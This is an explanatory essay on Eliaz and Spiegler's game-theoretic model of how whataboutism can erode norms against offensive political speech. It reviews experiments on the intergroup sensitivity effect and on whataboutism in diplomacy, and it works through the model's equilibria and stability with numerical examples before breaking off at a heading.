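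Evidence about criticism from the rival party is less encouraging. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reviews research on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful posts. People who receive such replies later post less hate speech, but exchanges between supporters of different parties either have no effect or polarize people further. Most of the counterspeech studies looked at racist posts on X (formerly Twitter), so it isn't clear how far they apply to ordinary political insults. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) adds that organized groups of critics can be effective, while individual critics can provoke more hate speech.

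### Why outsiders' criticism is easy to dismiss

People respond more negatively to criticism of their group when it comes from an outsider. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues named this the intergroup sensitivity effect in 2002. In a typical experiment, Australians read the same criticism of Australians, attributed to either an Australian or a foreigner. They consider the foreigner's comment less legitimate and less constructive. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) reports the same effect among African American, European American and Latin American students.

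In one sense, then, outsiders' criticism hurts more. In a later experiment, 827 American students read criticism of their own racial group and rated how insulting, irritating and threatening it was, among other things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.88 when the speaker was from another group and 2.97 when the speaker was from their own. But Eliaz and Spiegler's assumption is about how much a rebuke harms the offender, which may differ from how much it annoys them. A politician may be furious about a rebuke from the other party but lose nothing by it, because their supporters dismiss it.

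Criticism's effect on behaviour is less clear than its effect on feelings. Anna Rabinovich and Thomas Morton found in 2015 that criticism from outsiders strengthened people's intentions to protect the environment more than criticism from insiders did. Among the 827 students, willingness to act on the problems the speaker named did not depend on who the speaker was.

Psychologists have offered two explanations for the effect. People may be defending their own group, or they may be enforcing a general rule that outsiders should not criticize other groups. If the second is right, bystanders should also object to outside critics. Thürmer and McCrea (2021) tested this in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*. They noted that most of the classic studies had too few participants and relied on ratings that had no consequences for anyone. Their larger, preregistered experiment varied whether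 the critic and the participants each belonged to the criticized group. Participants objected more to outside critics, and bystanders did so even more strongly than members of the criticized group. A database of replications lists this as a successful replication of their earlier paper, *Beyond motivated reasoning*. A politician who tells the rival party to mind its own business may therefore find sympathy among people who belong to neither party.

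People also act on their dislike of outside critics. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (2022) summarizes ten experiments. In five of them, with 656 participants, people put off their own tasks to argue with an outside critic. In the other five, with 787 participants, they paid more to punish an outside critic than an insider who said the same thing. Such retaliation raises the penalty for condemning someone in another camp. In the running example, even a small increase in that penalty was enough to silence the undecided bystanders.

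Some psychologists have argued that groups judge their own wrongdoers more harshly than outsiders who do the same thing, because such members threaten the group's image. This prediction has done badly in replications. Across six experiments in France and the United States, the average difference was −0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06. Insiders do not seem to apply stricter standards, so if their condemnation carries more weight, it is probably because of who they are.

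Almost all the experiments on intergroup sensitivity concern criticism of a whole group. A rebuke for mocking somebody's husband is aimed at one person, whose camp can accept it without accepting any criticism of itself. Munger's first experiment is closer to the case in the model, but it suggests that an insider's rebuke hurts only sometimes and only for a while.

### How Americans react to "what about you?"

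In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States condemned this, Russia replied that in 2013 the Americans had forced down the plane of Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, while searching for the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden. Chow and Levin's *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024) uses this exchange to introduce two survey experiments on whether such replies work.

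The first, in August and September 2021, had 2,452 American participants. Each read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave 60 million dollars to an opposition candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a government held refugees in overcrowded, violent detention centres and planned to deport them. The offending country was randomly chosen from Russia, Turkey and Germany. In both stories the US government criticized the country and promised to punish it.

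Participants then read one of five responses from the accused country. It declined to comment, denied wrongdoing, or accused the United States of double standards by citing one of three kinds of American misdeed. The unrelated misdeed was the torture of terrorism suspects. The old but similar misdeeds included interference in at least 23 elections between 1946 and 1959 and the imprisonment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The recent and similar misdeeds were interference in at least 23 elections since 2000 and the treatment of migrants at the Mexican border. The story added that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation.

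| American misdeed cited in reply | Fall in approval of US behaviour | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar but old | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated | 7 points | No significant change |

These falls are relative to the response in which the accused country declined to comment. The results were similar when Chow and Levin compared whataboutism with a denial, so respondents were not just reacting to the country having answered. Earlier experiments did not compare replies with silence. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, and separately Bhatia and Oaksford, asked people to judge how reasonable various replies to an argument were. People usually found "you do it too" more reasonable than calling the speaker stupid or dishonest, but less reasonable than a logical counterargument.

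Americans were no more receptive to a friendly country, contrary to what Chow and Levin expected. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the accusation and by 22 when Germany did, and support for sanctions fell by 12 and 8 points respectively. The effect was smaller for Turkey, but only in the refugee story, perhaps because respondents already knew about Turkey's part in the Syrian refugee crisis. Chow and Levin suggest that the messenger matters little because the message is facts about the listener's own country. Research on intergroup sensitivity finds a different pattern, but the outsider in those studies is usually offering an opinion.

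They also asked participants whether the criticism reflected a genuine American commitment to democracy or human rights. Lower belief in that commitment accounted for nearly 32 per cent of the fall in approval. Doubts about whether the United States was the best country to police others accounted for about 12 per cent, and a sense that the two countries were morally equivalent for about 5 per cent. These shares depend on statistical assumptions about how the attitudes influence one another. But participants' own explanations, such as "Pot calling the kettle black", are consistent with these results.

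The results support the assumption that whataboutism can deflect criticism, even among citizens of the country whose criticism was under attack. But the deflection was only partial, whereas in Eliaz and Spiegler's model a successful rebuttal spares the offender the whole penalty from an external rebuke. In the running example, a partial reduction may not be enough to make a violation worthwhile. Suppose that everyone condemns violations and that each camp imposes half of the social sanction of 1. A violator loses 0.3 in guilt, 0.5 from their own camp and 0.5 from the rival camp. A defence that removes a fifth of the rival camp's share leaves a loss of 1.2, which still outweighs the temptation of 1. Breaking the norm becomes worthwhile only if the defence removes more than three-fifths of that share. An 18-point fall in approval doesn't translate directly into a fraction of the sanction removed.

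Whataboutism may also work differently in domestic politics than in diplomacy. Chow and Levin note that most Americans know little about international practice and that their views on foreign events are rarely tied to ideology, so a new fact could change their minds. Supporters of a party probably already know the usual accusations against it and have answers ready. The experiment doesn't show whether whataboutism works as well between parties as between governments.

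### Can the critic answer back?

In January 2022 Chow and Levin ran a second experiment with 3,200 Americans, in which the US government could reply to the accusation of double standards. In some versions it dismissed the accusation as a distraction. In others it said that, unlike the country it had criticised, it had reviewed its own conduct and was improving it. In others still, it defended its record by saying that it interfered in elections to promote democracy or that it had accepted more than 3.3 million refugees since 1975.

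None of these replies made a significant difference in the election story. In the refugee story, the reminder about accepting refugees reduced the effect of whataboutism on approval by 8 points, and admitting fault reduced it by 11. Both also restored some support for sanctions. Dismissing the accusation did not help.

In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, whataboutism fails if somebody in the critic's camp condemned the earlier offence. The closest thing to this condition in Chow and Levin's experiment is the admission of fault. The experiment did not vary whether Americans had objected to their own government's conduct at the time, so the condition remains mostly untested.

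A critic can also admit the same fault before anyone brings it up. Hornsey and colleagues found in 2008 that foreigners aroused less defensiveness when they criticized their own country too. Among the 827 American students, however, this approach barely changed the average negative rating, which was 3.84 when outsiders also criticized their own racial group and 3.88 when they did not. Praising the students' group first lowered the rating to 2.67. The results may differ because Hornsey's speakers admitted the same failing they criticized, while the speakers in the later experiment admitted different ones. Chow and Levin's results also suggest that similarity matters, since accusations were more effective when they cited similar misdeeds than when they cited unrelated ones.

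### Which offences are comparable?

In the model, someone using whataboutism can cite only offences committed in a setting at least as sensitive as the present one. Insulting a soldier, for instance, is worse on Memorial Day than on another day. Eliaz and Spiegler cite an experiment on how context affects reactions to offensive speech, reported in *Can Politicians Say That?* (Gift and Lastra Anadón, 2025). The researchers surveyed 3,162 Americans in December 2024, and each participant read about three invented candidates for a state legislature. Some candidates had made an insulting remark about an identity group, and the researchers randomly varied the remark, its target, the circumstances, and the candidate's response and background. Participants said whether they would ever consider voting for the candidate, how warmly they felt towards the candidate and how objectionable the behaviour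 was.

Any controversy of this kind more than doubled the chance that a participant would rule out voting for the candidate. Participants reacted more negatively when the remark targeted their own identity group, when the candidate belonged to the opposing party, and when there were aggravating circumstances (how recent the remark was, whether the candidate had planned it and whether it was part of a pattern).

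These findings support the general idea that context changes how offensive a remark is, but they don't test the model's version of it. Listeners learn something about the speaker from a planned remark, while an insult on Memorial Day is worse because of the occasion, which the experiment did not vary. Gift and Lastra Anadón had also predicted that participants would react most strongly to slurs, but participants did not. If people don't agree that slurs are worse than stereotypes, two camps may well disagree about whether one side's offence was as bad as the other's. *Whose Words Hurt?* describes two studies in which the speaker's intentions, the effect on the audience and whether the speaker belonged to the group in question all changed how offensive a statement seemed, to conservatives and progressives alike.

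Gift and Lastra Anadón also found that it made little difference whether the candidate apologized, made excuses, defended the remark or declined to comment. The defences they tested included playing the victim and going on the attack. By contrast, Kubin and von Sikorski, in *Claims of Victimhood Shield Politicians from Political Scandals*, found in four American studies with 3,013 participants that a politician accused of scandal could benefit from claiming to be a victim. The results may differ because Gift and Lastra Anadón pooled claims of victimhood with other defences. If claims of victimhood do work, politicians can deflect criticism without finding any misconduct on the other side, so even a camp with a clean record could have its criticism deflected.

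### Fair charge or evasion?

Logicians traditionally treat "you do it too" (*tu quoque*) as a fallacy, because an act can be wrong whatever its critic has done. If both parties have mocked an opponent's family, both may have behaved badly. But a charge of inconsistency may still show that the critic cares less about the rule than about winning, and many of Chow and Levin's respondents seem to have taken it that way. Fact-checkers in the stories had confirmed the accusations, so these respondents may have been drawing a sensible conclusion from true information.

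A charge of inconsistency can also be evidence about what the rule is. Chow and Levin give the example of Karl Dönitz, the German admiral tried at Nuremberg, who escaped punishment for unrestricted submarine warfare after his lawyer showed that the US Navy had fought similarly in the Pacific. The argument was relevant because a court can hardly punish one side for breaking a rule that the other side also broke. Similarly, a politician who cites a dozen unpunished jokes about spouses may be correctly pointing out that no norm against such jokes is in force.

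B. D. McClay (2022), writing in *The Hedgehog Review*, distinguishes trying to widen outrage from trying to make it impossible to express. During the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, some people brought up the war in Yemen, in which the United States was complicit. McClay does not count this as whataboutism in itself, because they wanted others to care about Yemen as well as object to the invasion. McClay also doubts that inconsistency usually shows bad faith, since attention is limited and people often let pass in a friend what they would condemn in a stranger.

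By this test, the politician's reply is fair if it means "condemn both" and evasive if it means "condemn neither". The two can be hard to tell apart because both cite the same earlier insult. McClay suggests looking at how often the person responds to what a critic has said and how often they only question the critic's motives. The difference matters a lot for the norm, because someone who condemns both insults adds to the number of people upholding the rule, while someone who uses one to excuse the other reduces it. Chow and Levin found that whataboutism lowered support for punishing the accused country, but their main measures don't show whether it also made Americans want their own government to behave better.

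## How can deflecting criticism destroy a norm?

A politician who answers criticism with "your side did it too, and none of you objected" uses the rival party's past silence to weaken criticism of a new offence. If the politician's own party also stays silent, the rival party can use the same excuse for its next offence. Eliaz and Spiegler modelled where this process ends. In some settings, fewer people uphold the norm than would without deflection, and in others nobody does.

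### Who moves, and when

The model has two rival camps, each with very many members. Each episode takes place in a setting, such as an ordinary debate or the week of a funeral, that determines who can offend whom. Every setting in which one camp can offend has a matching, equally sensitive setting in which the other camp can.

Two numbers, g and b, describe how sensitive a setting is. Each member of the speaker's camp gets some pleasure, v, from the offensive remark, and v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and g. Each member of the rival camp takes an amount of offence between 0 and b. Both g and b lie between 1 and 2, and a more sensitive setting has a lower g and a higher b.

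An episode unfolds as follows:

1. Chance picks a setting, which everyone can see.
2. Chance picks a member of the speaker's camp, who either makes the offensive remark or refrains. Refraining ends the episode.
3. After an offence, chance picks another person, from either camp with equal probability. This person either condemns what has happened, which ends the episode, or lets it pass, in which case chance picks someone else.

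Suppose Ann, of party A, mocks an opponent's husband. A journalist asks Ben, also of party A, about the remark, and he changes the subject. Carol, of party B, then says Ben should be ashamed of keeping quiet. Because Ben let the remark pass, Ann escapes the penalty and he faces it instead. Condemnation always falls on whoever most recently offended or kept quiet.

The payoffs treat Ann and Ben alike:

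- Someone who refrains or condemns gets 0.
- Someone who offends or keeps quiet gets v if the next person lets it pass.
- If the next person belongs to the same camp and condemns, the payoff is v − 1.
- If the next person belongs to the rival camp and condemns, the payoff is also v − 1, unless whataboutism deflects the criticism. In that case it is v.

Ben enjoys staying silent because it means standing by an attack on the other side. He might find it personally satisfying, or he might enjoy seeing the party's supporters energized. Since g is greater than 1, some people would offend even if they were certain to be condemned. These people, whom Eliaz and Spiegler call fanatics, make up (g − 1)/g of a camp, or about 9 per cent at g = 1.1 and 23 per cent at g = 1.3.

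Each member of the rival camp follows a fixed rule and condemns with probability λb, where λ (lambda) measures how readily outsiders speak up. Condemning someone in the other camp takes an effort that varies from person to person between 0 and some maximum, and people do it only if their offense at the remark outweighs the effort. If the maximum effort is at least b, the chance of this is b divided by twice the maximum, so λ is 1 divided by twice the maximum.

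The examples below use λ = 0.45 and b = 1.2, so an outsider condemns 54 per cent of the time. These values fit the main model but do not quite fit the rationale, because they imply a maximum effort of 1.11, which is less than b. Under the rationale, the chance of condemnation would be 53.7 per cent.

### A payoff that depends on expectations

To deflect criticism, an offender must recall a case in which a member of the critic's camp made an offensive remark in a setting at least as sensitive as the present one. Nobody in that camp can have condemned the remark or the silence that followed.

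The offender chooses which kind of setting to cite, but the particular episode that comes to mind is random. If the critic's camp behaved well in that episode, the rebuttal fails. The chance of success therefore depends on how the critic's camp usually behaves, which in the model is how everyone expects its members to behave in equilibrium.

This makes the model a psychological game, a game in which payoffs depend on people's beliefs as well as their actions. In *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) give the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty about tipping less than the driver expects. Suppose the passenger has 50 dollars and feels 2 dollars' worth of guilt for every dollar by which the tip falls short. If the driver expects 5 dollars, a tip of 5 leaves the passenger with 45. If the driver expects 10, the same tip also causes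 10 dollars' worth of guilt, which leaves the equivalent of 35, and the passenger would do better to tip 10. In an ordinary game, the driver's expectation would not affect the passenger's payoff from a tip of 5.

Similarly, Ann's payoff after Carol condemns her is v or v − 1, depending on what people expect of Carol's party on other occasions. Nothing Ann or Carol does in the episode changes it.

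Eliaz and Spiegler use the definition of equilibrium from John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, who introduced psychological games in 1989. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) point out in *Dynamic psychological games* that the 1989 framework lets payoffs depend only on the beliefs people hold before play starts, and they extend it to also cover beliefs that change during play. For instance, someone who trusts a partner with money reveals an expectation that the partner will share it, which may make the partner feel guiltier about keeping it.

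The whataboutism model uses only initial beliefs, which keeps it simple but means that a party cannot improve its reputation during play. Party A's rebuttals depend on how party B is expected to behave from the outset. Real audiences would gradually find those rebuttals less convincing if party B started condemning its own members.

### The norm when nobody can deflect

To isolate the effect of whataboutism, Eliaz and Spiegler first solve a benchmark version of their model in which it is impossible. In this version, every condemnation lowers its target's payoff by 1.

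Let x be the share of the speaker's camp who refrain from the remark, or condemn it if somebody else makes it. One number covers both because the two choices have the same payoffs. Someone who offends or keeps quiet faces a member of the rival camp half the time, who condemns with probability λb, and a member of their own camp the other half, who condemns with probability x. The expected penalty is

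½λb + ½x.

People offend or keep quiet if their pleasure is at least this large. Since pleasure is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and g, the share of people below the penalty is the penalty divided by g. That share must equal x, so

x = (λb + x)/(2g).

Solving for x gives the benchmark share, written c:

c = λb/(2g − 1).

At g = 1.1, c is 0.54/1.2, or 45 per cent. The expected penalty is then 0.27 from outsiders plus 0.225 from insiders, which makes 0.495, and 45 per cent of people have a pleasure below 0.495. At g = 1.3, c is 0.54/1.6, or about 34 per cent.

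Eliaz and Spiegler show that everyone must use the same cutoff, meaning the pleasure above which they offend or keep quiet, however long an episode has lasted. Each person's cutoff depends on the cutoff of the next person in line, and the equations imply that any deviation from the constant solution must be 2g times as large for each successive person. At g = 1.1, the constant cutoff is 0.495. If the first person used 0.5 instead, the deviation would have to grow by a factor of 2.2 each time, and the eighth person would need a cutoff of about 1.74, but nobody's pleasure exceeds 1.1.

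The benchmark norm never disappears. Even if nobody in the speaker's camp condemned anything, outsiders would impose an expected penalty of 0.27, and anyone whose pleasure was below that would refrain or condemn. Their condemnation would raise the penalty for the others. The response curve is a straight line that starts at about 25 per cent and rises by less than half a point for each extra point of compliance, so it crosses the diagonal once, at 45 per cent. By contrast, the running example had two lasting outcomes because all its social sanctions came from people who complied.

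### What whataboutism changes

With whataboutism available, outside criticism hurts only if the offender can't deflect it. Let q be the chance that it sticks. The expected penalty becomes ½λbq + ½x, and the same steps as before give

x = c·q.

The share of people who uphold the norm equals the share who would do so if outside criticism always stuck, multiplied by the chance that it does stick. That chance depends in turn on how many people uphold the norm, because an offender deflects criticism by pointing to the rival camp's record, and the two camps behave alike.

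A recalled episode supports a rebuttal if a member of the critic's camp offended, which has probability 1 − x, and if the episode ended without condemnation from that camp. At every step, the episode is equally likely to pass to either camp. Members of the critic's camp would condemn their own side with probability x, and members of the offender's camp would condemn with probability λb. The chance that the offender's camp got there first is therefore λb/(λb + x). Outside criticism sticks whenever the rebuttal fails, so

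q = 1 − (1 − x)·λb/(λb + x) = x(1 + λb)/(λb + x).

Substituting this into x = c·q gives an equation with two solutions. One is x = 0. The other is x = c(1 + λb) − λb, and since λb equals c(2g − 1), it simplifies to

x = cθ, where θ = λb − 2g + 2.

If θ (theta) is negative, the solution x = cθ would be a negative share of people, which is impossible, so only x = 0 remains. The share of people who uphold the norm is therefore max(0, cθ), which is cθ when the norm can survive and zero otherwise.

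At g = 1.1, θ is 0.54 − 2.2 + 2, or 0.34. The share upholding the norm falls from 45 per cent to 0.45 × 0.34, or 15.3 per cent. Offenders can deflect outside criticism with probability 1 − θ, or 66 per cent of the time. The expected penalty falls to about a third of what it was, with 0.092 coming from outsiders and 0.077 from insiders. At g = 1.3, θ is −0.06, and the norm collapses.

Whataboutism directly weakens only outsiders' criticism, but insiders' condemnation falls as well. People condemn their own side partly because staying silent is risky, and silence is less risky when they can deflect outsiders' criticism of it. Suppose offenders begin to use whataboutism in a society where 45 per cent uphold the norm, and g is 1.1. With that record, outside criticism sticks 70 per cent of the time, so the share upholding the norm drops to 31.5 per cent. The next offenders can then point to a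 worse record. Criticism now sticks only 57 per cent of the time, and the share drops to 26 per cent, then to 22 and 20, and eventually settles at 15.3.

At g = 1.3, the same calculation gives 34 per cent, then 20, 14, 11 and 9 per cent. The figure is below 4 per cent after ten rounds and keeps falling towards zero. This sequence shows why the damage goes so far beyond the first loss, although the equilibrium conditions do not describe a process over time.

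The table keeps λb at 0.54 and varies only g. An occasion here means a single chance to offend.

| g | Share upholding the norm, benchmark | Share upholding the norm, with whataboutism | Occasions ending in a successful rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 49% | 22% | 31% |
| 1.1 | 45% | 15% | 44% |
| 1.2 | 39% | 5% | 74% |
| 1.3 | 34% | 0% | 100% |

A rise in g from 1.1 to 1.2 reduces the share by a seventh in the benchmark, but by almost two-thirds with whataboutism. In both cases, more people in the speaker's camp become eager enough to offend or keep quiet. With whataboutism, the same change in the rival camp also matters because it provides more material for rebuttals.

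The norm survives only if λb is greater than 2(g − 1). In the example, λb is 0.54, so the norm survives at g = 1.1 but fails at g = 1.3, with the threshold at g = 1.27. Compliance declines smoothly to zero as the setting becomes less sensitive, whereas in the basic running example it drops straight from 100 per cent to zero.

Eliaz and Spiegler interpret the choices as speech because of the whataboutism rebuttal, which is hard to make sense of except as an argument about who condemned what. Without the rebuttal, the benchmark could equally describe physical acts that help one camp and harm the other, with a downside that depends on whether others go along.

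### Why total collapse is always possible

The solution x = 0 exists whatever the values of g, b and λ. If nobody ever condemns their own camp, every episode the offender recalls is an offense by the critic's camp that none of its members condemned, so every rebuttal succeeds. Outside criticism therefore never hurts, and there is no inside criticism, so offending carries no penalty. Even someone who would enjoy the remark only slightly makes it.

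In this outcome, outsiders condemn as often as they did before. Carol still objects to every insult from party A, and party A always has an answer. An observer would see constant outrage even though the norm has collapsed.

Collapse is thus an equilibrium even at g = 1.1, as is 15.3 per cent compliance. Eliaz and Spiegler show that only the equilibrium with the smallest amount of offensive speech is dynamically stable, meaning that behaviour returns to it after small disturbances.

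### Why offenders cite an equal offence

So far we have assumed that each camp has only one setting. If there are several, an offender can look for examples in any setting at least as sensitive as the present one. Suppose λ is still 0.45 and there are three occasions on which a politician might mock an opponent's husband.

| Occasion | g | b | Share upholding the norm, benchmark | Share upholding the norm, with whataboutism | Chance that a recalled episode supports a rebuttal |
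|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary debate | 1.3 | 1.2 | 34% | 0% | 100% |
| The week he falls ill | 1.2 | 1.3 | 42% | 8% | 81.5% |
| The week of his funeral | 1.05 | 1.4 | 57% | 30% | 47% |

Someone who mocks an ill politician may cite the other party's jokes about illness or about funerals. The jokes about illness are the better defence, because the other party is less likely to have condemned them. The more sensitive a setting is, the more often people condemn their own side's offences in it, and the harder it is to find an offence that went uncriticized. So offenders always cite the least sensitive setting they are allowed to, which is the same kind of setting as the present one.

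Eliaz and Spiegler prove this by starting with the most sensitive setting, where the twin is the only option. They work out the share of people who uphold the norm there, and use it to show that offenders in the next most sensitive setting would rather cite that setting's own twin. They then repeat the argument down the ranking.

The result is a sensitivity threshold, with the norm holding in every setting above it and vanishing in every setting below it. In the example, the lowest possible threshold lies between the ordinary debate and the week of illness. Higher thresholds are possible, so the norm might hold only for funerals, or not at all. But it cannot hold during an illness if it has collapsed at funerals, because anyone who joked about the illness could cite the other party's funeral jokes, which nobody in that party had condemned, and the rebuttal would always succeed. If one camp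 stops condemning its own members in some setting, the other camp can likewise cite that silence in its own equally or less sensitive settings, and the norm collapses there too.

The rule that the cited setting must be at least as sensitive helps protect the norm at funerals. Without it, someone who joked at a funeral could cite ordinary debates, the rebuttal would work every time, and the norm would collapse there too. Audiences may not apply the rule strictly, although Chow and Levin found that whataboutism is more effective when it cites similar, recent misdeeds.

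### What if the camps differ?

The camps in the model are mirror images, which keeps the algebra manageable. Suppose instead that members of party A have g = 1.1 and members of party B have g = 1.3, while outsiders on both sides still condemn 54 per cent of the time. Each party's share now depends on the other's record:

- share in A = 0.45 × the chance that B's criticism of A sticks,
- share in B = 0.3375 × the chance that A's criticism of B sticks.

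If each party faced a rival like itself, 15.3 per cent of party A's members would uphold the norm and none of party B's would. When the two parties face each other, 6.5 per cent of party A's members and 5.6 per cent of party B's uphold it. More of party B's members uphold the norm because they can find fewer uncriticized offences to cite in deflecting criticism, but the share in party A falls by more than half.

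The norm survives in both parties only if the product of their (2g − 1) values is less than (1 + λb)². With λb = 0.54, the limit is about 2.37. If party B had g = 1.5, the product would be 1.2 × 2.0 = 2.4, and the norm would collapse in party A as well. A party can therefore lose a norm that it would have kept against a more restrained opponent.

This calculation assumes, as the model does, that audiences hold a whole party responsible for its members' silence. Even if Carol once objected loudly when a member of party B made a similar joke, Ann's rebuttal succeeds if she recalls another episode in which nobody in party B objected. In practice, Carol could reply that she had condemned such jokes herself, and many listeners would probably accept that.

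### What if offenders remember more?

Random recall looks like the strangest assumption, since a politician's staff can search for the most damaging example. Eliaz and Spiegler defend it as a compromise that gives offenders some control over what they cite but no guarantee of success. In their account, the offender, or an ally arguing for them, chooses a kind of setting and then recalls a specific episode at random. They compare this with economic models in which people choose where to search but not what they find there.

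However, an offender with allies may get more than one chance to deflect criticism. Suppose the offender can recall two independent episodes, either of which is enough to deflect it. Outside criticism then sticks only if both fail, which has probability q², so the condition becomes x = c·q². This has a positive solution only if (1 + λb)² is at least 4(2g − 1). Since λb is less than 1 and g is greater than 1, the left side is always below 4 and the right side is always above 4, so a second chance destroys the norm in every setting, however sensitive.

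The offender also benefits because an episode ends at the first condemnation, whoever makes it. If a member of party A objects to a party B member's joke before anyone else in party B has had a chance to, party B looks as if it let the joke pass. For a given x, outsiders who criticize more promptly therefore make rebuttals easier. A real audience, however, might wait a day or two before deciding that a party had kept silent.

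But a real rebuttal may remove only part of the penalty. If it removes half, outsiders' criticism still carries some penalty even when nobody condemns their own side, so total collapse is no longer an equilibrium. At g = 1.3, the share upholding the norm is then 25 per cent instead of zero. If the rebuttal removes nine-tenths, the share is still 12 per cent. Chow and Levin found that deflection was only partial in disputes between governments, which counts against total collapse.

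### What if some rebukes hurt less?

Every effective condemnation in the model imposes a penalty of 1 on its target. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, because only the size of the pleasure relative to the penalty matters. But near the threshold, a small change in the penalty has a large effect. At g = 1.3, raising the penalty from 1 to 1.1 increases the share upholding the norm from zero to 7 per cent.

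The formula also assumes, more questionably, that an insider's rebuke hurts exactly as much as an outsider's rebuke that the offender can't deflect. *Partisanship versus principles*, a survey experiment with 3,531 American voters, found that voters punished a corrupt politician significantly more when the politician's own party condemned the corruption, and that condemnation by the opposition had a weaker effect. If the same is true of offensive speech, the norm is more fragile than the formula implies. At g = 1.1, the norm survives only if an outsider's undeflected rebuke hurts at least 78 per cent as much as an insider's.

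Insiders' rebukes must also be strong enough to sustain the norm. If an outsider's rebuke still lowers a violator's payoff by 1, an insider's must lower it by at least 0.66 on average for the norm to survive at g = 1.1. Munger found that rebukes on Twitter from insiders with few followers had no significant effect, which suggests that the average insider's rebuke may be much weaker than those of the most influential insiders.

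Outsiders in the model also speak up just as often when they know their criticism will fail. This makes sense if they condemn to vent their feelings, as the rationale for λb implies. But if some of them condemn to impose a penalty, they will stop when the penalty disappears. Suppose outsiders speak half as often when criticism never sticks, and that this rate rises linearly to its full level when criticism always sticks. At g = 1.1, the benchmark share is still 45 per cent, because criticism always sticks there, but the share with whataboutism falls from 15.3 to 2.4 per cent.

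### What does a condemner give up?

In the model, someone who condemns a member of their own camp loses only the pleasure of standing by the attack. A person with a pleasure of 0.1 loses 0.1 by speaking, and a person with no pleasure loses nothing. The model leaves out angry colleagues, lost favour and suspicion of disloyalty, as well as any gain in status or relief from a guilty conscience.

Adding a small cost of either kind changes the results a great deal. Suppose that condemning a member of one's own camp costs an extra 0.01, a hundredth of the penalty for being condemned, while refraining in the first place still costs nothing extra. At g = 1.1, the norm then collapses, as it does for any extra cost above about 0.007. When slightly fewer people condemn their own side, rebuttals succeed a little more often, which makes silence safer and reduces condemnation further. Earlier models of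 punishment had trouble explaining why people would condemn at all, and this one avoids that problem partly by leaving such costs out.

Guilt can prevent this collapse. The model has no guilt, since nobody's pleasure from offending or keeping quiet is ever negative. Eliaz and Spiegler note that their results would hold if pleasure were not spread evenly between 0 and g, but total collapse does require that nobody dislikes offending or keeping quiet. Suppose instead that everyone who does either feels guilt worth 0.01. A few people then refrain or condemn even when they face no criticism. Because their camp is no longer always silent, it can't deflect all outside criticism, and this persuades more people to condemn. At g = 1.3, where the norm had vanished, about 8 per cent now uphold it. With guilt of 0.05, the share is 21 per cent.

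## When several outcomes are possible, which should we expect?

At g = 1.1, the whataboutism model has two equilibria. In one, 15.3 per cent of each camp uphold the norm. In the other, nobody does, and offenders deflect every criticism from outside their camp. In both, no one gains by changing their behaviour alone, so the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. Game theorists try to choose between such outcomes by asking what would happen if something disturbed them. The answer can depend on how large the disturbance is and how long one waits.

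### Small disturbances

An outcome is dynamically stable if a small disturbance dies out instead of growing. This depends on the slope of the response curve where it meets the diagonal. If compliance starts one percentage point above an equilibrium and the slope there is 0.5, compliance will be half a point above in the next round and a quarter of a point above in the round after that. If the slope is 1.5, the gap grows to 1.5 points and then 2.25. An equilibrium on a rising curve is therefore stable when the slope is below one and unstable when it is above one.

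In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, suppose a share x of each camp upholds the norm. Outside criticism then sticks with probability φ(x) = x(1 + λb)/(λb + x), and the share who would choose to uphold the norm is c·φ(x). At total collapse, where x is zero, the slope of this curve is

(1 + λb)/(2g − 1).

The slope at zero exceeds one exactly when θ is positive, which is also the condition for the norm to survive. With λb = 0.54 and g = 1.1, this slope is 1.54/1.2, or about 1.28. If 1 per cent of each camp begin to condemn their own side, rebuttals fail slightly more often, and 1.26 per cent uphold the norm in the next round. The share reaches 7 per cent after ten rounds and 14 per cent after 20, then settles at 15.3 per cent. The slope at that level is 1.2/1.54, or 0.78, so small disturbances shrink by about a fifth each round.

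The two slopes are always reciprocals. Whenever the model has a positive equilibrium, that equilibrium is stable and collapse is unstable. At g = 1.3, collapse is the only equilibrium and its slope is 0.96, so a 1 per cent share of people upholding the norm shrinks to 0.95 per cent in the next round and keeps shrinking.

The March 2026 version of the paper contains a slip in its formal definition of stability, which uses φ(c·x), while the proof uses c·φ(x), the curve described here. Under the printed definition, the slope at the 15.3 per cent equilibrium is 1.01, so neither outcome would count as stable. The proof's version fits the idea of people responding to one another's behaviour, and it supports the published result.

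This calculation changed both camps together, but one of them can start a recovery alone. When several shares affect one another, a table of slopes replaces the single slope. An equilibrium is then stable if every eigenvalue of the table is smaller than one in absolute value. The eigenvalues are the factors by which particular combinations of disturbances grow or shrink in each round. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano, 2026) applies this test to families who may follow either, both or neither of two customs, such as female genital cutting and child marriage.

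For the two parties at g = 1.1, the eigenvalues at collapse are 1.28 and −1.28. If 1 per cent of party A start condemning their own side while nobody in party B does, party B's offenders find it slightly harder to deflect party A's criticism. As a result, 1.26 per cent of party B uphold the norm in the next round. That improves party B's record, so 1.58 per cent of party A uphold the norm in the round after. If people in both parties adjust gradually, the two shares rise together.

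When a norm covers several settings, the order in which it recovers matters. In the earlier example, jokes about an opponent's husband are made in an ordinary debate, in the week he falls ill and in the week of his funeral. The slopes at collapse are 0.96, 1.13 and 1.48, so the norm can recover in the last two settings. But offenders may cite uncriticized jokes from more sensitive occasions, so recovery has to begin with funerals. Testing each setting separately, as Eliaz and Spiegler do, doesn't show this order, but it doesn't change which equilibrium is stable.

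### When both outcomes pass

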